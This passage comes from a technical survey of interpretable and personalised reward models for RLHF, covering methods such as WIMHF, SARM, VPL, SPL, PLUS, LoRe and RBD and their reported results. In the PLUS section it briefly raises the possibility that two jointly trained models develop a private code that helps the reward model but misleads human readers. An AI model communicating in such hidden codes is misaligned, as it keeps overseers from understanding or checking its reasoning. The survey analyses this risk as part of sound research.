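Movva and colleagues compared ICAI with WIMHF on five datasets, using each method's top 10 features. With length held constant, 43 of WIMHF's 50 features significantly predicted choices, compared with 28 of ICAI's. In a regression that included both sets, the counts were 34 and 21. ICAI did not find LMArena visitors' preferences for unsafe responses and for headings and lists, or the sustainability effect. Its principles were broader; one was that a response should answer the question directly with specifics. On PKU-SafeRLHF, however, ICAI had 8 significant features in the joint regression and WIMHF had only 4.

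The WIMHF team ran this comparison themselves, and counting significant features favours a method that finds many narrow patterns. ICAI can also produce useful results from a few dozen preference comparisons, whereas an autoencoder needs a large dataset. Since both methods contributed significant features to the joint regression, a developer with enough data could reasonably use both.

*From Weights to Words* (2026) takes a third approach, which starts from the reasons people give for their choices. A language model condenses these into a small set of dimensions, each with a name, a summary and a description of its low and high ends. This "top-down" method aims to find meaningful dimensions that automated, "bottom-up" discovery misses. It depends more than WIMHF on people knowing why they chose as they did, and Wu's results cast doubt on this in some cases.

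### Reward models built from readable features

An explanation of the data may not match what a reward model has learned from them. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, tried to make the reward model itself readable. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the internal activations of a Llama-3 model as it read ordinary web text. Then they cut the language model off at its middle layer, attached the autoencoder's encoder there, and computed the reward as

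r = sum over i of w(i) × z(i)

where z(i) is the strength of feature i in the response and w(i) is a learned weight. In the version built from the 8-billion-parameter Llama, there are 65,536 features, of which at most 192 are active at once. Training uses ordinary comparisons and the Bradley-Terry loss. The result, called SARM, lets a developer trace any score to the features that produced it.

GPT-4o described the features based on the passages that activated them. A feature for calculations and programming and one for ethical considerations had positive weights, while features for offensive language and for harmful advice had negative weights. These labels fit the examples only loosely. The "ethical considerations" feature was also active on a polite closing line that invited further questions, and the "derogatory and offensive" feature was active on a mild joke about tourists in a bar.

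SARM's weights are easy to edit. Multiplying the weight of one safety-related feature raised scores for good responses to safety prompts and barely changed scores elsewhere. This is direct evidence of what the reward model responds to, which neither WIMHF nor ICAI provides, although the experiment didn't train a policy on the edited scores. However, reward training keeps the autoencoder fixed but changes the layers beneath it, so a feature may no longer mean what it did when the autoencoder learned it.

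SARM also has only one weight per feature for all raters, so opposite tastes can still cancel out. It doesn't show whether a weight came from raters' taste, a labelling error or a coincidence like the one with sustainability.

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) applies a sparse autoencoder to a reward model and identifies a pattern in the features that separates stable preferences from unstable ones. Developers could use this pattern to flag scores they shouldn't trust.

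In *SparseRM*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) aimed mainly to build a reward model that takes few resources to train. They took existing sparse autoencoders for Gemma and Llama models and counted how often each feature was active in preferred and rejected responses. They kept the 128 features most skewed towards preferred responses and the 128 most skewed towards rejected ones. For each response, the reward model measures how far the language model's internal activations point in each feature's direction. A small network turns these 256 measurements into a score, and the language model itself needs no further training.

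SparseRM therefore partly explains the data, since it identifies features that distinguish preferred responses from rejected ones. But its small network can combine its inputs in complicated ways, so unlike SARM, it doesn't give each feature a single weight. The experiments also covered only truthfulness and safety, where one response in each pair was meant to be better for everyone, so they don't show whether SparseRM can find dimensions on which raters disagree.

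High accuracy doesn't confirm that the selected directions are the meaningful ones, because almost any set of directions contained most of the information needed to predict the choices in these datasets. On safety data from PKU-SafeRLHF, the selected directions predicted choices with 94.4% accuracy, compared with 93.0% for random directions. The differences on the other two datasets were 2.2 and 2.9 percentage points.

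### What readability costs

WIMHF's average is 67%, but its results vary widely between datasets. The table shows the AUC for the fine-tuned reward model, for a simple predictor that uses all 1,536 embedding numbers, and for the readable features.

| Dataset | Reward model | Full embeddings | Readable features | Features' share of the reward model's gain over chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 0.716 | 0.712 | 0.700 | 93% |
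| PRISM | 0.722 | 0.674 | 0.671 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.769 | 0.711 | 0.687 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.833 | 0.770 | 0.717 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.789 | 0.647 | 0.587 | 30% |

On average, the features fall 0.094 short of the reward model. About two-thirds of that gap is between the reward model and the full embeddings, which are also unreadable. The remaining third comes from reducing the embeddings' 1,536 numbers to a few features. Much of the loss therefore comes from using a fixed, general-purpose embedding of the responses, and a better embedding might recover some of it without making the features less readable. For instance, including how a response relates to its prompt raised the embedding predictor's AUC on HH-RLHF from 0.647 to 0.674.

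According to *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026), another source of loss is that methods of this kind learn their features separately from the reward. An autoencoder keeps the differences that help it reconstruct the embeddings, whether or not raters care about them. In Community Alignment, one feature concerned food and cooking, which had little effect on choices. Conversely, a single false sentence in a long answer could decide a rater's choice but hardly change the embedding. Another problem the paper raises is that the weights usually stay the same for every input, so a feature that matters only for some prompts gets one compromise weight.

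Building features into the reward model seems to lose less accuracy. The largest version of SARM scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, compared with 71.8 for Skywork-Llama-8B, a strong ordinary reward model nearly twice its size. Replacing the trained autoencoder with a randomly initialised layer reduced SARM's score to 68.4, so the learned features helped. But SARM uses up to 192 features per response, which makes it harder to read than a list of four.

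SparseRM's test accuracy was at most 0.3 points below that of a version that used all the language model's activations. When each version was used to filter training data for a policy, the sparse one led to results that were 0.3 to 1.2 points better. The SparseRM paper suggests that the selected directions changed less when the policy began producing text unlike the original training data. These small differences give no sign that sparsity harmed the policy.

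A developer can use WIMHF to examine the data and decide which preferences to keep, then train an ordinary reward model on the result. The examination is more trustworthy when WIMHF's features capture more of what the reward model can predict. They capture most of it on LMArena but less than a third on HH-RLHF, so a feature's absence from the HH-RLHF list is weak evidence that raters ignored it.

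## Inferring each rater's preferences with a latent variable

A dataset's readable features may show that some raters prefer paragraphs to bulleted lists, but inferring what a particular rater prefers requires some of her own choices. Even a few can be informative. Suppose half of raters like detail and choose the more detailed answer 80% of the time, while the other half choose it 20% of the time. One rater, Ana, chooses it in three out of four comparisons. The probability of her exact sequence of choices is 0.8³ × 0.2 = 0.1024 if she likes detail and 0.2³ × 0.8 = 0.0064 if she doesn't. The first probability is 16 times the second, so by Bayes' theorem she likes detail with probability 16/17, or about 94%.

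To predict Ana's next choice, we average over both possibilities. She will choose the detailed answer with probability (16/17 × 0.8) + (1/17 × 0.2), or about 76%. This prediction also depends on the starting proportions. If only 10% of raters liked detail, the probability that Ana is in that group, given the same four choices, would be only 64%.

To do this calculation, developers need to know what types of rater there are, how common each type is and how each type chooses. They rarely know any of this. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method that learns to approximate the calculation from the comparisons.

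### How Variational Preference Learning works

Variational Preference Learning (VPL) replaces the list of types with a vector z, which stands for whatever hidden context makes one rater differ from another. Two networks learn together. The encoder reads a handful of one rater's comparisons and outputs a probability distribution over z. The reward model then scores each response using both the text and a value of z drawn from that distribution, so the same response can get a high score for Ana and a low one for Ben. The predicted chance that a rater chooses A is

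P(A over B, given z) = σ(r(A, z) − r(B, z))

In the language version, a frozen language model turns each prompt and response into a list of numbers. A small network combines the lists for the two responses with the rater's choice, and an attention layer merges the results from all of the rater's comparisons. The output is a mean and a standard deviation for each of the 512 or 1,024 entries of z. Since all raters share one encoder, a new user only has to answer a few questions, without any retraining. VPL needs several labels that the developer knows came from the same person, but it doesn't need names or demographic details.

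In Bayesian terms, the distribution before anyone has seen Ana's choices is the prior, and the distribution afterwards is the posterior. In the example with two types, the prior was 50/50 and the posterior was 94/6. VPL's prior is usually a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for each entry of z. The encoder's output is its estimate of the posterior. Training maximises

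average of ln P(the rater's choice, given z) − w × KL(posterior, prior)

where KL is the same measure of distance that policy training uses, and w is a separate weight.

The first term rises when z helps to predict the rater's choices, which encourages the encoder to tell raters apart. The second term penalises it for doing so. For an entry of z with mean m and standard deviation s, the KL distance is ½ × (m² + s² − 1 − ln s²). It is 0 if the encoder returns the prior, and about 2.3 if it returns a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5. This penalty discourages the encoder from memorising the quirks of a few choices. It also keeps the vectors for different raters in the same region, so a developer can draw a random z from the prior and expect it to represent a plausible person.

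### Putting raters on the same scale

Poddar and colleagues found that the learned rewards had very different scales for different values of z. This is because comparisons reveal only the gaps between scores, and a consistent rater's choices hardly restrict the size of those gaps. If Ana always picks the better of two responses, a gap of 5 explains her choices almost as well as a gap of 50. Suppose the reward model gives three responses scores of 0, 5 and 10 for Ana, and 0, 50 and 100 for Ben. A policy trained on both sets of rewards would learn mostly from Ben's, although nothing in the data shows that he cares more.

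Their solution replaces each score with the average predicted chance that the response beats a sample of others:

rescaled reward of A = average over B of σ(r(A, z) − r(B, z))

Ana's three scores become about 0.003, 0.5 and 0.997, and Ben's become 0, 0.5 and 1. In the simulated maze described below, policies trained on these rewards succeeded more often than those trained on the raw rewards. Dividing each rater's rewards by their average failed badly.

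The rescaled reward is the model's estimate of a single rater's Borda count, so it too depends on which other responses are in the sample and discards most of the information about how strong the rater's preferences are.

### Choosing informative questions

Some comparisons reveal much more about a rater's type than others. If one type chooses the detailed response 80% of the time and the other chooses it 20% of the time, a single choice provides about 0.28 of the 1 bit needed to be certain of the rater's type. A comparison provides no information if both types choose the same response 95% of the time, or if both choose at random. The most informative comparisons are those on which different types choose differently and each type chooses consistently.

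VPL looks for such questions by sampling many small sets of comparisons. For each set, it runs the encoder on every possible combination of answers and estimates how much the answers would reveal about z. In the simulated control tasks, the best sets let a policy adapt as well as it did with twice as many random questions. VPL runs this search only once, after training, so every new user gets the same questions. A system that chose each question based on earlier answers could save users more time.

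### The experiments of 2024

Poddar and colleagues simulated all the raters in their experiments. Their simplest language dataset, Pets, has a single prompt that asks the model to talk about one kind of pet. GPT-4 wrote 100 sentences each about birds, cats, dogs and rabbits. Both types of rater like birds best and rabbits least, but one prefers dogs to cats and the other cats to dogs.

The harder dataset, UltraFeedback-P, uses a public collection of chatbot responses that GPT-4 scored for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following. Each simulated rater considers only one of these attributes and chooses the response that GPT-4 scored higher on it. One version has two types of rater, for helpfulness and honesty, and the other has four, one for each attribute. The table shows how often each reward model predicted the simulated choice.

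| Data and language model | Ordinary reward model | Distributional reward model | VPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets, all pairs, GPT-2 | 94.9% | 95.0% | 100% |
| Pets, dogs against cats only, GPT-2 | 63.3% | 70.6% | 100% |
| UltraFeedback-P, two types, GPT-2 | 49.8% | 49.6% | 74.8% |
| UltraFeedback-P, two types, Llama-2-7B | 47.2% | 49.5% | 76.4% |
| UltraFeedback-P, four types, GPT-2 | 53.5% | 52.9% | 61.5% |

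The gains with two types are large partly because of how the researchers built the test. They kept only the pairs on which the two types disagreed, so a model that can't tell raters apart can't do much better than 50%. VPL's 75% therefore shows that its vectors distinguished the two types, but not how much VPL would help on ordinary feedback, where people often agree.

In a separate test on the choices of the honesty type alone, the ordinary model scored 77.0% and VPL 77.2%, so VPL did no harm when there was only one set of preferences to learn. But its 61.5% on the mixture of four types was well below what seems possible when the type is known.

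For the UltraFeedback-P experiments, Poddar and colleagues set the weight w to 0, which removed the second term of the objective and let the encoder make its distributions arbitrarily narrow. These results support giving the reward model a vector for each rater, but they provide little evidence about whether the spread of the encoder's distributions is a good measure of uncertainty on language data.

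VPL succeeded more clearly in simulated control tasks. In a maze where raters wanted a robot to reach different goals, the ordinary reward model averaged the goals and led the robot to the wrong place. VPL inferred each rater's goal from a few comparisons, and its policy did about as well as one given the goal directly. In another task, raters ranked five places in a home where a robot might put a bowl. Even with 100 simulated raters, whose rankings included most of the 120 possible ones, VPL beat the other methods. The section on steering covers the policies used in these tasks, which take z as an input.

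### Posterior collapse

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that VPL often learns to treat all raters alike. When this happens, the encoder returns the same distribution whatever choices it is given. In the example with two types, this would be like leaving the probability that Ana likes detail at 50% even after she chose the detailed answer a hundred times. Researchers had long known of this failure, called posterior collapse, in other latent-variable models, but Kim and Kim believe they were the first to report it in preference learning.

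They suggest two causes. First, z is hard to learn because the encoder has to compress several long texts and some noisy choices into one vector. Early in training, its output is therefore unstable and of little use to the reward model. Second, the reward model already sees the full prompt and response, so it can do fairly well without z. It can learn that most raters prefer correct, fluent answers without any information about the individual rater.

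The KL penalty then makes the problem worse. Once the reward model stops using z, telling raters apart no longer improves the first term of the objective but still increases the penalty, so the encoder does best by returning the prior for every rater. Kim and Kim observed this during training, where the encoder's means and standard deviations differed between raters at first, then drifted towards 0 and 1 respectively. Because z is then only noise, the reward model gains nothing from using it again.

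Other teams have seen the same collapse. Koo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences*, trained VPL on HH-RLHF data that stayed on separate devices to protect privacy. Each device had so few comparisons that the KL penalty outweighed the gain in accuracy, and the vectors for helpfulness and harmlessness merged into one cluster. With one small language model, they also had to hide the model's own preference between the two responses in half of the training steps, because it was so strong that it left little for z to explain. This fits Kim and Kim's second cause. Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*, also report collapse in simulated control tasks that are longer or have many possible states.

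Kalra and colleagues also object that VPL needs a fixed number of answers from each new user, but this seems to apply only to the version for control tasks. The attention layer in the language version accepts a varying number of comparisons, and Poddar and colleagues trained it on two to eight per rater for the four-type data.

### How to detect collapse

A collapsed model is easy to miss because it predicts choices about as well as an ordinary reward model. Kim and Kim's swap test checks the encoder directly. It reverses every choice in one rater's comparisons to create an imaginary rater with the opposite preferences, then runs the encoder on both versions. If the encoder produces the same distribution for both, it isn't using the choices. On the Pets data, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model collapsed under this test but a 3-billion-parameter one did not, so a larger language model doesn't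 necessarily prevent collapse. In the run that didn't collapse, reversing the choices changed the sign of the distribution's mean and left its variance almost unchanged.

Another measure is the number of active units, the entries of z whose mean varies between raters by more than a small threshold. If no entries are active, the encoder has collapsed. But active entries aren't necessarily useful. On the two-type data, VPL with the 3-billion-parameter model had 88% of its units active at one setting, but predicted only 62.37% of choices correctly, compared with 62.25% for an ordinary reward model. Its vectors differed between raters but contained little information about their preferences.

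A more direct check is to change the rater's vector, z, and see whether the predictions get worse. Kim and Kim replaced it with random noise from the prior, and in collapsed runs this barely changed the predicted probability of the rater's choices. A developer could also give the reward model another rater's vector. If Ben's vector predicts Ana's choices as well as her own does, the system isn't personalising anything, even if the swap test and the active units show no problem.

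### Swap-guided Preference Learning

Kim and Kim's own method, Swap-guided Preference Learning (SPL), makes three changes to VPL. The first turns the pattern from the healthy run into a training goal. For each rater, it adds a penalty

½ × (1 + cos(μ, μ′)) + η × ½ × (1 − cos(ℓ, ℓ′))

where μ and ℓ are the encoder's means and log-variances for the real choices, and μ′ and ℓ′ are those for the reversed choices. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and −1 for opposite ones. The penalty is therefore lowest when reversing the choices reverses the means and leaves the variances alone. The number η, set to 0.1 in the main experiments, makes the means count for more than the variances.

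The second change lets the encoder produce more complicated distributions than a normal one, which has only a single peak. It passes z through two steps of the form

new z = shift + scale × old z

where small networks compute the shift and the scale. These networks also use an extra vector c from the encoder, which SPL splits into a part that flips when the choices flip, (c − c′)/2, and a part that stays the same, (c + c′)/2. If one entry of c is 3 for Ana and −1 for her imaginary opposite, the two parts are 2 and 1. The part that flips controls the shift, and the part that stays the same controls the scale. This keeps information about what Ana prefers separate from background information about the texts she happened to compare.

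The third change is in how the reward model uses z. VPL attaches z to the numbers that represent the response, while SPL uses z to calculate a multiplier and an offset for each of those numbers. This is meant to give z more influence on the score when it carries a clearer signal.

These are the main results with the 3-billion-parameter model, for the same KL weight in VPL and SPL:

| Method | Two types, accuracy | Two types, active units | Four types, accuracy | Four types, active units |
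|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 62.25% | – | 57.07% | – |
| VPL | 62.37% | 88% | 57.03% | 0% |
| SPL | 63.28% | 93% | 61.56% | 82% |

On the four-type data, VPL collapsed, with no active units, at all three KL weights that Kim and Kim tried, with both the 3-billion and 8-billion-parameter models. SPL never collapsed and took less than 2% more computing time. But its advantage over an ordinary reward model was only 4.5 percentage points with four types and 1 point with two. When Kim and Kim gave the encoder two to four comparisons per rater instead of up to eight, the four-type advantage fell to 1.2 points, so a user who answers only two or three questions may notice little difference.

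Poddar and colleagues reported much larger gains for VPL on data with the same name, but the results are hard to compare. Kim and Kim's version of UltraFeedback-P is far larger, with about 111,000 training examples for the four types. Their ordinary reward model scored 62% with two types, so those types almost certainly agreed on some pairs, whereas in the 2024 version they disagreed on every pair. Kim and Kim also tested only three KL weights, all small but above zero, and so didn't test the setting that Poddar and colleagues used.

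Kim and Kim also tested the three changes separately and in combination on the four-type data. With the 8-billion-parameter model, the more flexible distribution mattered most. It was the only change that helped on its own, raising accuracy from 57.2% to 59.1%. Combining it with either of the others gave about 62.1%, and using all three gave 62.2%. With the 3-billion-parameter model, the swap penalty mattered more, and removing it cut accuracy from 61.6% to 58.5%.

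Because SPL trains the encoder to pass the swap test, passing it is no longer good evidence that the vectors are meaningful. A fix by Koo and colleagues has the same problem. They sort the devices into groups of equal size and pull each group's vectors towards a separate point, which produces well-separated clusters but would tend to do so even if the groups had little to do with people's preferences. Better evidence for either method would be that a rater's vector predicts that rater's new choices, and that another rater's vector predicts them less well.

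The use of simulated raters limits all of these results. Each simulated rater follows GPT-4's score for a single attribute, whereas a real person may value honesty in medical advice and entertainment in a story. It's also unclear whether GPT-4's separate scores for honesty and truthfulness correspond to different kinds of people. SPL can recover simple types that the researchers put into the data, but these results don't show that real raters fall into similar types.

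### Vectors from real people's answers

*VISTA* (Xu, Adams et al., 2026) applies a similar encoder to real answers from the World Values Survey. The data cover 5,652 respondents from the United States and the United Kingdom, who each answered about 130 questions on topics such as religion, politics and trust in science. The encoder takes some of a person's answers and produces a vector with 32 entries, which a second network uses to predict the person's other answers. *VISTA* adds SPL's swap penalty to prevent collapse. It also adjusts the encoder's estimate for each person with 100 small training steps on that person's answers, because one encoder for everybody may fit some people poorly.

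They tested the vectors by swapping them between people. Predictions from a respondent's own vector were 8.7 percentage points more accurate than predictions from someone else's. This is good evidence that the vectors contain information about individuals. However, respondents were answering direct questions about their values, and those answers may be easier to learn from than choices between two chatbot responses.

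VISTA also chooses its questions one at a time, updating the person's distribution after each answer and then picking the question expected to reveal the most about the answers it has to predict. It stops when the best remaining question is expected to reveal only a small fraction as much as the best first question. On the World Values Survey, it stopped after 6% of the questionnaire and kept 94% of the improvement from using all the answers. Standard adaptive testing kept at most 42%.

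A simpler alternative is to put the person's answers into a language model's prompt as text. Xu and colleagues compared this with using the vector to adjust the same model, Llama-3-8B. On the World Values Survey, the vector was 2.6 points more accurate overall, but the two methods were about equal on the questions that divided people most. Substituting another person's information also reduced the accuracy of both methods by about the same amount. The vector's overall advantage on this survey therefore probably comes from what the system learned about respondents in general, not from a better representation of each individual. On a smaller survey of 858 Americans, the two methods were about equally accurate, though the vector did more to distinguish one person from another.

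### Summaries in place of vectors

*Learning to Summarize User Information for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Nam, Wan and colleagues, 2025) replaces the vector with a short written summary of the user, which the user can read and correct, unlike a vector. In its method, Preference Learning Using Summarization (PLUS), a language model writes the summary from the user's past conversations, and the reward model takes the summary as input along with each response. Unlike VPL, PLUS can learn about a user from conversations in which the user never compared two responses.

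An untrained language model often summarises the wrong things. According to the project page, *Preference Learning Using Summarization (PLUS)*, it may leave out whether a user prefers cats or dogs and describe preferences that have nothing to do with the choice at hand. PLUS therefore trains the summariser with reinforcement learning. After the summariser has written a complete summary z, it receives the reward

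ln σ(r(chosen response, z) − r(rejected response, z))

which is higher when the summary helps the reward model to predict the user's choice. If the reward model gives the chosen response a 50% chance, the reward is −0.69, and at 90% it is −0.11. Training alternates between the two models, so the summariser learns which details help the reward model and the reward model learns to use them.

Across their tests, Nam and colleagues report that PLUS improved the accuracy of an ordinary reward model by 11% to 77%. It also beat the best existing personalised reward model by 25% on new users and topics. Giving the reward model a user's whole history instead of a summary worked less well when the topic of conversation changed. They also trained PLUS on 1,000 participants from PRISM, the dataset of real conversations described earlier, and gave the resulting summaries to GPT-4o. Its responses with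 a summary beat its default responses 72% of the time. (The section on checking recovered preferences looks at comparisons on real users, including a method called SynthesizeMe.)

GPT-4o's improvement also suggests that the summaries convey at least some useful information in ordinary language. Two models that train together could develop a private code, in which a phrase helps the reward model but misleads a human reader. GPT-4o took no part in the training, so it would not have learned such a code.

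Readable summaries create a privacy risk because anyone who obtains one can understand it. PRISM participants often discussed their values or controversial subjects, so a summary that predicts their choices well may state their politics or religion. Vectors are harder to read but not necessarily private. In VISTA, the main direction in which the vectors changed the language model's behaviour matched an interpretable scale of values. Where the system placed new respondents on that scale had a correlation of 0.73 with their actual positions.

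Summaries can also contain invented details. *RLPF* (2024), which trained a similar summariser on records of people's activities, found that summaries from the untrained model sometimes mentioned popular films, such as *The Godfather*, that weren't in the user's history. Training reduced such errors but didn't eliminate them. PLUS has no direct protection against them because it rewards summaries for helping to predict choices, not for being true. For instance, a summary that falsely called Ana an engineer would receive a high reward if it helped the reward model correctly predict that she likes technical detail. Ana could correct the mistake if the developer showed her the summary, but the reward model might then predict her choices less well.

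## Splitting rewards into shared dimensions or rater types

VPL describes each rater with hundreds of numbers, and a neural network determines how those numbers affect the scores. A simpler model gives all raters the same few reward functions and lets them differ only in how they weight each one:

reward for a rater = w₁ × r₁(response) + w₂ × r₂(response) + … + w_K × r_K(response)

All raters share the functions r₁ to r_K, but each rater has their own weights. Researchers call the shared functions a reward basis, base reward functions or reward features. The weighted sum is the same as in the example of Ana and Ben, except that the developer doesn't have to know the dimensions in advance. Training fits the functions and the weights together, using comparisons labeled with rater IDs.

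Suppose training has produced one function that measures detail and another that measures warmth, and response A has one unit more detail and one unit less warmth than response B. A rater with weights of 0.9 on detail and 0.1 on warmth scores A 0.8 higher than B and picks A 69% of the time. A rater with the opposite weights picks A 31% of the time. Averaging their weights gives 0.5 for each dimension, which predicts that A is picked 50% of the time. This is correct for their pooled choices but wrong by 19 percentage points for each rater.

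The idea comes from recommender systems. A film service can store ratings in a table with a row for each viewer and a column for each film. Most cells are empty, but if every row is a mix of a few basic patterns, the service can estimate the missing ratings from the few that each viewer has given. For a language model, the table would need a column for every possible response to every prompt, so RLHF methods instead learn functions that can score any text.

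### LoRe, reward factorisation and PAL

Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, build their basis on an existing reward model. They leave that model unchanged and take the 4,096 numbers it computes for each response just before the final score. A matrix with one row per basis function turns these numbers into K scores. Training then adjusts the matrix and every rater's weights to minimise

average over raters of [average over the rater's comparisons of −ln σ(w · R(chosen) − w · R(rejected))]

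where R is the list of K scores and w · R is their weighted sum. Averaging within each rater first means that someone with 500 comparisons counts no more than someone with 5. For a new user, the developer freezes the matrix and fits only the weights.

LoRe's weights can't be negative and must add up to one, so each rater's reward is a weighted average of the basis functions. With five basis functions, LoRe has to estimate only four free parameters for a new user. With those five functions and 643 raters, it trains about 24,000 parameters, compared with about 2.4 million for the version of VPL that Bose and colleagues tested. But LoRe can't give Ben a weight of −0.5 on detail, so it needs a separate basis function that rewards brevity. It also can't represent preferences more extreme than those in the basis functions.

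*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) uses the same weighted sum but lets the weights be any real numbers, including negative ones, so one function for detail can serve both Ana and Ben. The paper also notes that some existing algorithms can adapt a language model's output to any weighted sum of rewards while the model is in use, so a new user doesn't need a new policy.

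PAL, a 2024 method, gives each rater an ideal point and assumes they prefer answers closer to it, as in the model that Canal and colleagues studied. In the PAL-A version, this point is a weighted average of a few prototypes that all raters share. Suppose three answers have 0, 1 and 2 units of detail, and the prototypes are at 0 and 2. A rater who weights the prototypes equally has an ideal point of 1, so they like the middle answer best. A reward that only multiplies the amount of detail by a weight can't express this preference, because a positive weight favours the most detailed answer and a negative weight favours the least detailed.

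An ideal-point model is still a kind of weighted sum. The medium-loving rater's score for an answer with d units of detail is −(d − 1)², or −d² + 2d − 1. The constant cancels in comparisons and the −d² is the same for every rater, so only the multiplier on d depends on the rater's ideal. PAL therefore adds a shared function with the same weight for every rater. In another version, PAL-B, the ideal also depends on the prompt, so Ana could want a long answer about tax and a short one about the capital of France.

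### LoRe's reported gains and a bug in its code

Bose and colleagues tested these methods on three datasets. The table shows how often each method predicted the choice on new pairs, averaged over people in the training data and new people.

| Data | Ordinary reward model | VPL | PAL | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated users, very diverse | 86.4% | 86.5% | 85.7% | 93.8% |
| Reddit summaries, 40 real raters | 63.7% | 63.1% | 64.1% | 66.5% |
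| PRISM, 1,286 real people | 62.5% | 61.4% | 64.9% | 71.0% |

The simulation gave LoRe an advantage because each simulated user combined the scores of ten existing reward models using non-negative weights that added up to one, which is the structure LoRe assumes. The PRISM result seemed more impressive because LoRe had fewer than four examples per person on average. Its accuracy was 71.0% both for people in the training data and for new people.

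But *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) reports a bug in LoRe's released code. The code stored each chosen response as plain text and each rejected response as a Python list, so the rejected one reached the reward model with brackets and quotation marks around it. A reward function could predict every choice, including those in the test data, by penalising brackets. When Eldagla and colleagues formatted both responses the same way, accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the original reward model.

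They report that private correspondence with Bose and colleagues indicates the bug affected the published accuracies. The published PRISM figure was 71% rather than 98%, so it's unclear how much of it came from the bug. The Reddit results may also need correcting. In hindsight, because new people's choices were predicted as accurately as familiar people's after so few examples, the results suggest a signal shared by everyone rather than individual tastes.

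### Why a basis need not mean anything

Even if a basis predicts choices correctly, its dimensions may not be meaningful. We can replace detail and warmth in the example with their sum (detail + warmth) and difference (detail − warmth). The raters' rewards stay the same if their weights change as follows.

| Rater | Weight on detail | Weight on warmth | Weight on the sum | Weight on the difference |
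|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly wants detail | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Mostly wants warmth | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | −0.4 |

Responses A and B are equal on the sum and differ by 2 on the difference, so the reward gaps are still 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 and −0.8, and the predictions are still 69% and 31%. Any reversible way of mixing the functions gives the same predictions, as long as the weights change to compensate. This is called rotation ambiguity, although the mixing can also stretch the functions.

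More comparisons can't resolve this ambiguity because every version of the basis functions predicts the same choices. Eldagla and colleagues point out that the functions can be mixed to give one of them any degree of similarity to a concept such as honesty, without changing any predictions. A developer who labelled the first function "detail" and built a slider for it might find that the slider also made answers warmer.

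Eldagla and colleagues describe the ambiguity as a drawback of dropping LoRe's constraint on the weights. The constraint rules out the mix in the table, which has a weight of −0.4, but it allows other mixes. For example, the first basis function could be 0.9 × detail + 0.1 × warmth and the second 0.1 × detail + 0.9 × warmth. The raters' weights would then be (1, 0) and (0, 1), which also satisfy the constraint, although neither function measures a single quality.

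### Reward Basis Decomposition

Eldagla and colleagues' method, Reward Basis Decomposition (RBD), avoids interpreting individual basis functions. It writes each rater's weights as a population part, shared by everyone, plus a personal deviation. In the example, the population part of the reward is 0.5 × detail + 0.5 × warmth. The personal parts are 0.4 × (detail − warmth) for one rater and −0.4 × (detail − warmth) for the other. Mixing the basis functions changes neither part, so a developer can examine them separately. Weights can be positive or negative, and training minimises

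prediction loss + a × (size of the shared reward)² + b × (average squared size of the personal deviations)

where a and b are settings that the developer chooses. A high b keeps the model from treating every odd choice as a personal taste.

The researchers tested RBD on 200 raters from Community Alignment, who had given a median of 225 comparisons each. The original reward model predicted 64.0% of held-out choices. RBD did 3.0 percentage points better, while the corrected LoRe with five or more basis functions did 3.2 points worse. LoRe had largely memorised its training data, predicting 99.5% of the choices in it but about 61% on new pairs.

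None of RBD's gain came from personalisation. When the researchers set all the personal deviations to zero, accuracy changed by −0.07 points (standard deviation 0.19). Removing the penalty on the deviations made no difference, and neither did looking only at raters with at least 200 comparisons. For 60 new raters, the shared reward alone predicted 66.6% of choices. Fitting a personal deviation to five of a rater's comparisons reduced this to 65.4%, and fitting it to 50 gave 66.1%.

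On PRISM, the shared reward also beat the original model, 63.3% to 59.0%. But on both datasets, a rater's own reward predicted their choices no better than another rater's did. VISTA, by contrast, had gained 8.7 points in a similar test on survey answers.

This null result could mean that the raters had few stable differences, or that RBD failed to find them. To check, the researchers simulated 60 raters with known preferences, who chose opposite responses on 37% of pairs. A single shared reward predicted 52% of choices, while each rater's own reward predicted 91%. Even one basis function with positive and negative weights reached 89%, so most of the simulated differences lay along a single dimension. RBD was worse at identifying individual raters than at predicting their choices, and it matched about half of them to someone else's preferences.

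In another check, they split PRISM participants into two groups and planted opposite preferences in them by altering the numbers that describe each response. With 15 pairs per person, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%, so RBD can find a strong preference with this little data. But even the weakest planted signal was half as large as the typical difference between two responses, and real preferences may be much weaker.

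Movva and colleagues did find differences between Community Alignment raters, most clearly over lists and paragraphs. Both results can be right, because knowing a rater's weak preference may barely improve predictions of their choices. Suppose 18% of raters choose paragraphs over lists 55% of the time, everyone else usually chooses lists, and one pair in eight offers that choice. Knowing which raters prefer paragraphs would raise accuracy on their list-or-paragraph pairs from 45% to 55%, but it would raise overall accuracy by only 0.18 × 0.10 × 0.125, or about 0.2 percentage points. That is about the same size as the random variation in RBD's result.

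The shared reward was also hard to interpret. Eldagla and colleagues compared its direction in the space of the 4,096 numbers with directions for 11 concepts. They found each concept's direction by having a Claude model write pairs of responses that differed in that concept. Seven concepts matched the reward better than random directions did, but only weakly, with absolute cosines between 0.03 and 0.08. When a different model wrote the pairs for six of the concepts, the old and new directions had an average cosine of only 0.67. For repetition, the cosine was −0.25, so even the sign of a match could depend on which model wrote the pairs.

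Avoiding rotation ambiguity also doesn't guarantee a unique direction. The researchers fitted RBD separately to each half of the Community Alignment raters. The scores from the two shared rewards had a correlation of 0.92, but the cosine similarity between their directions was only 0.37. Responses vary little in many of the 4,096 dimensions, so quite different directions can produce almost the same ranking.

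### Sorting raters into types

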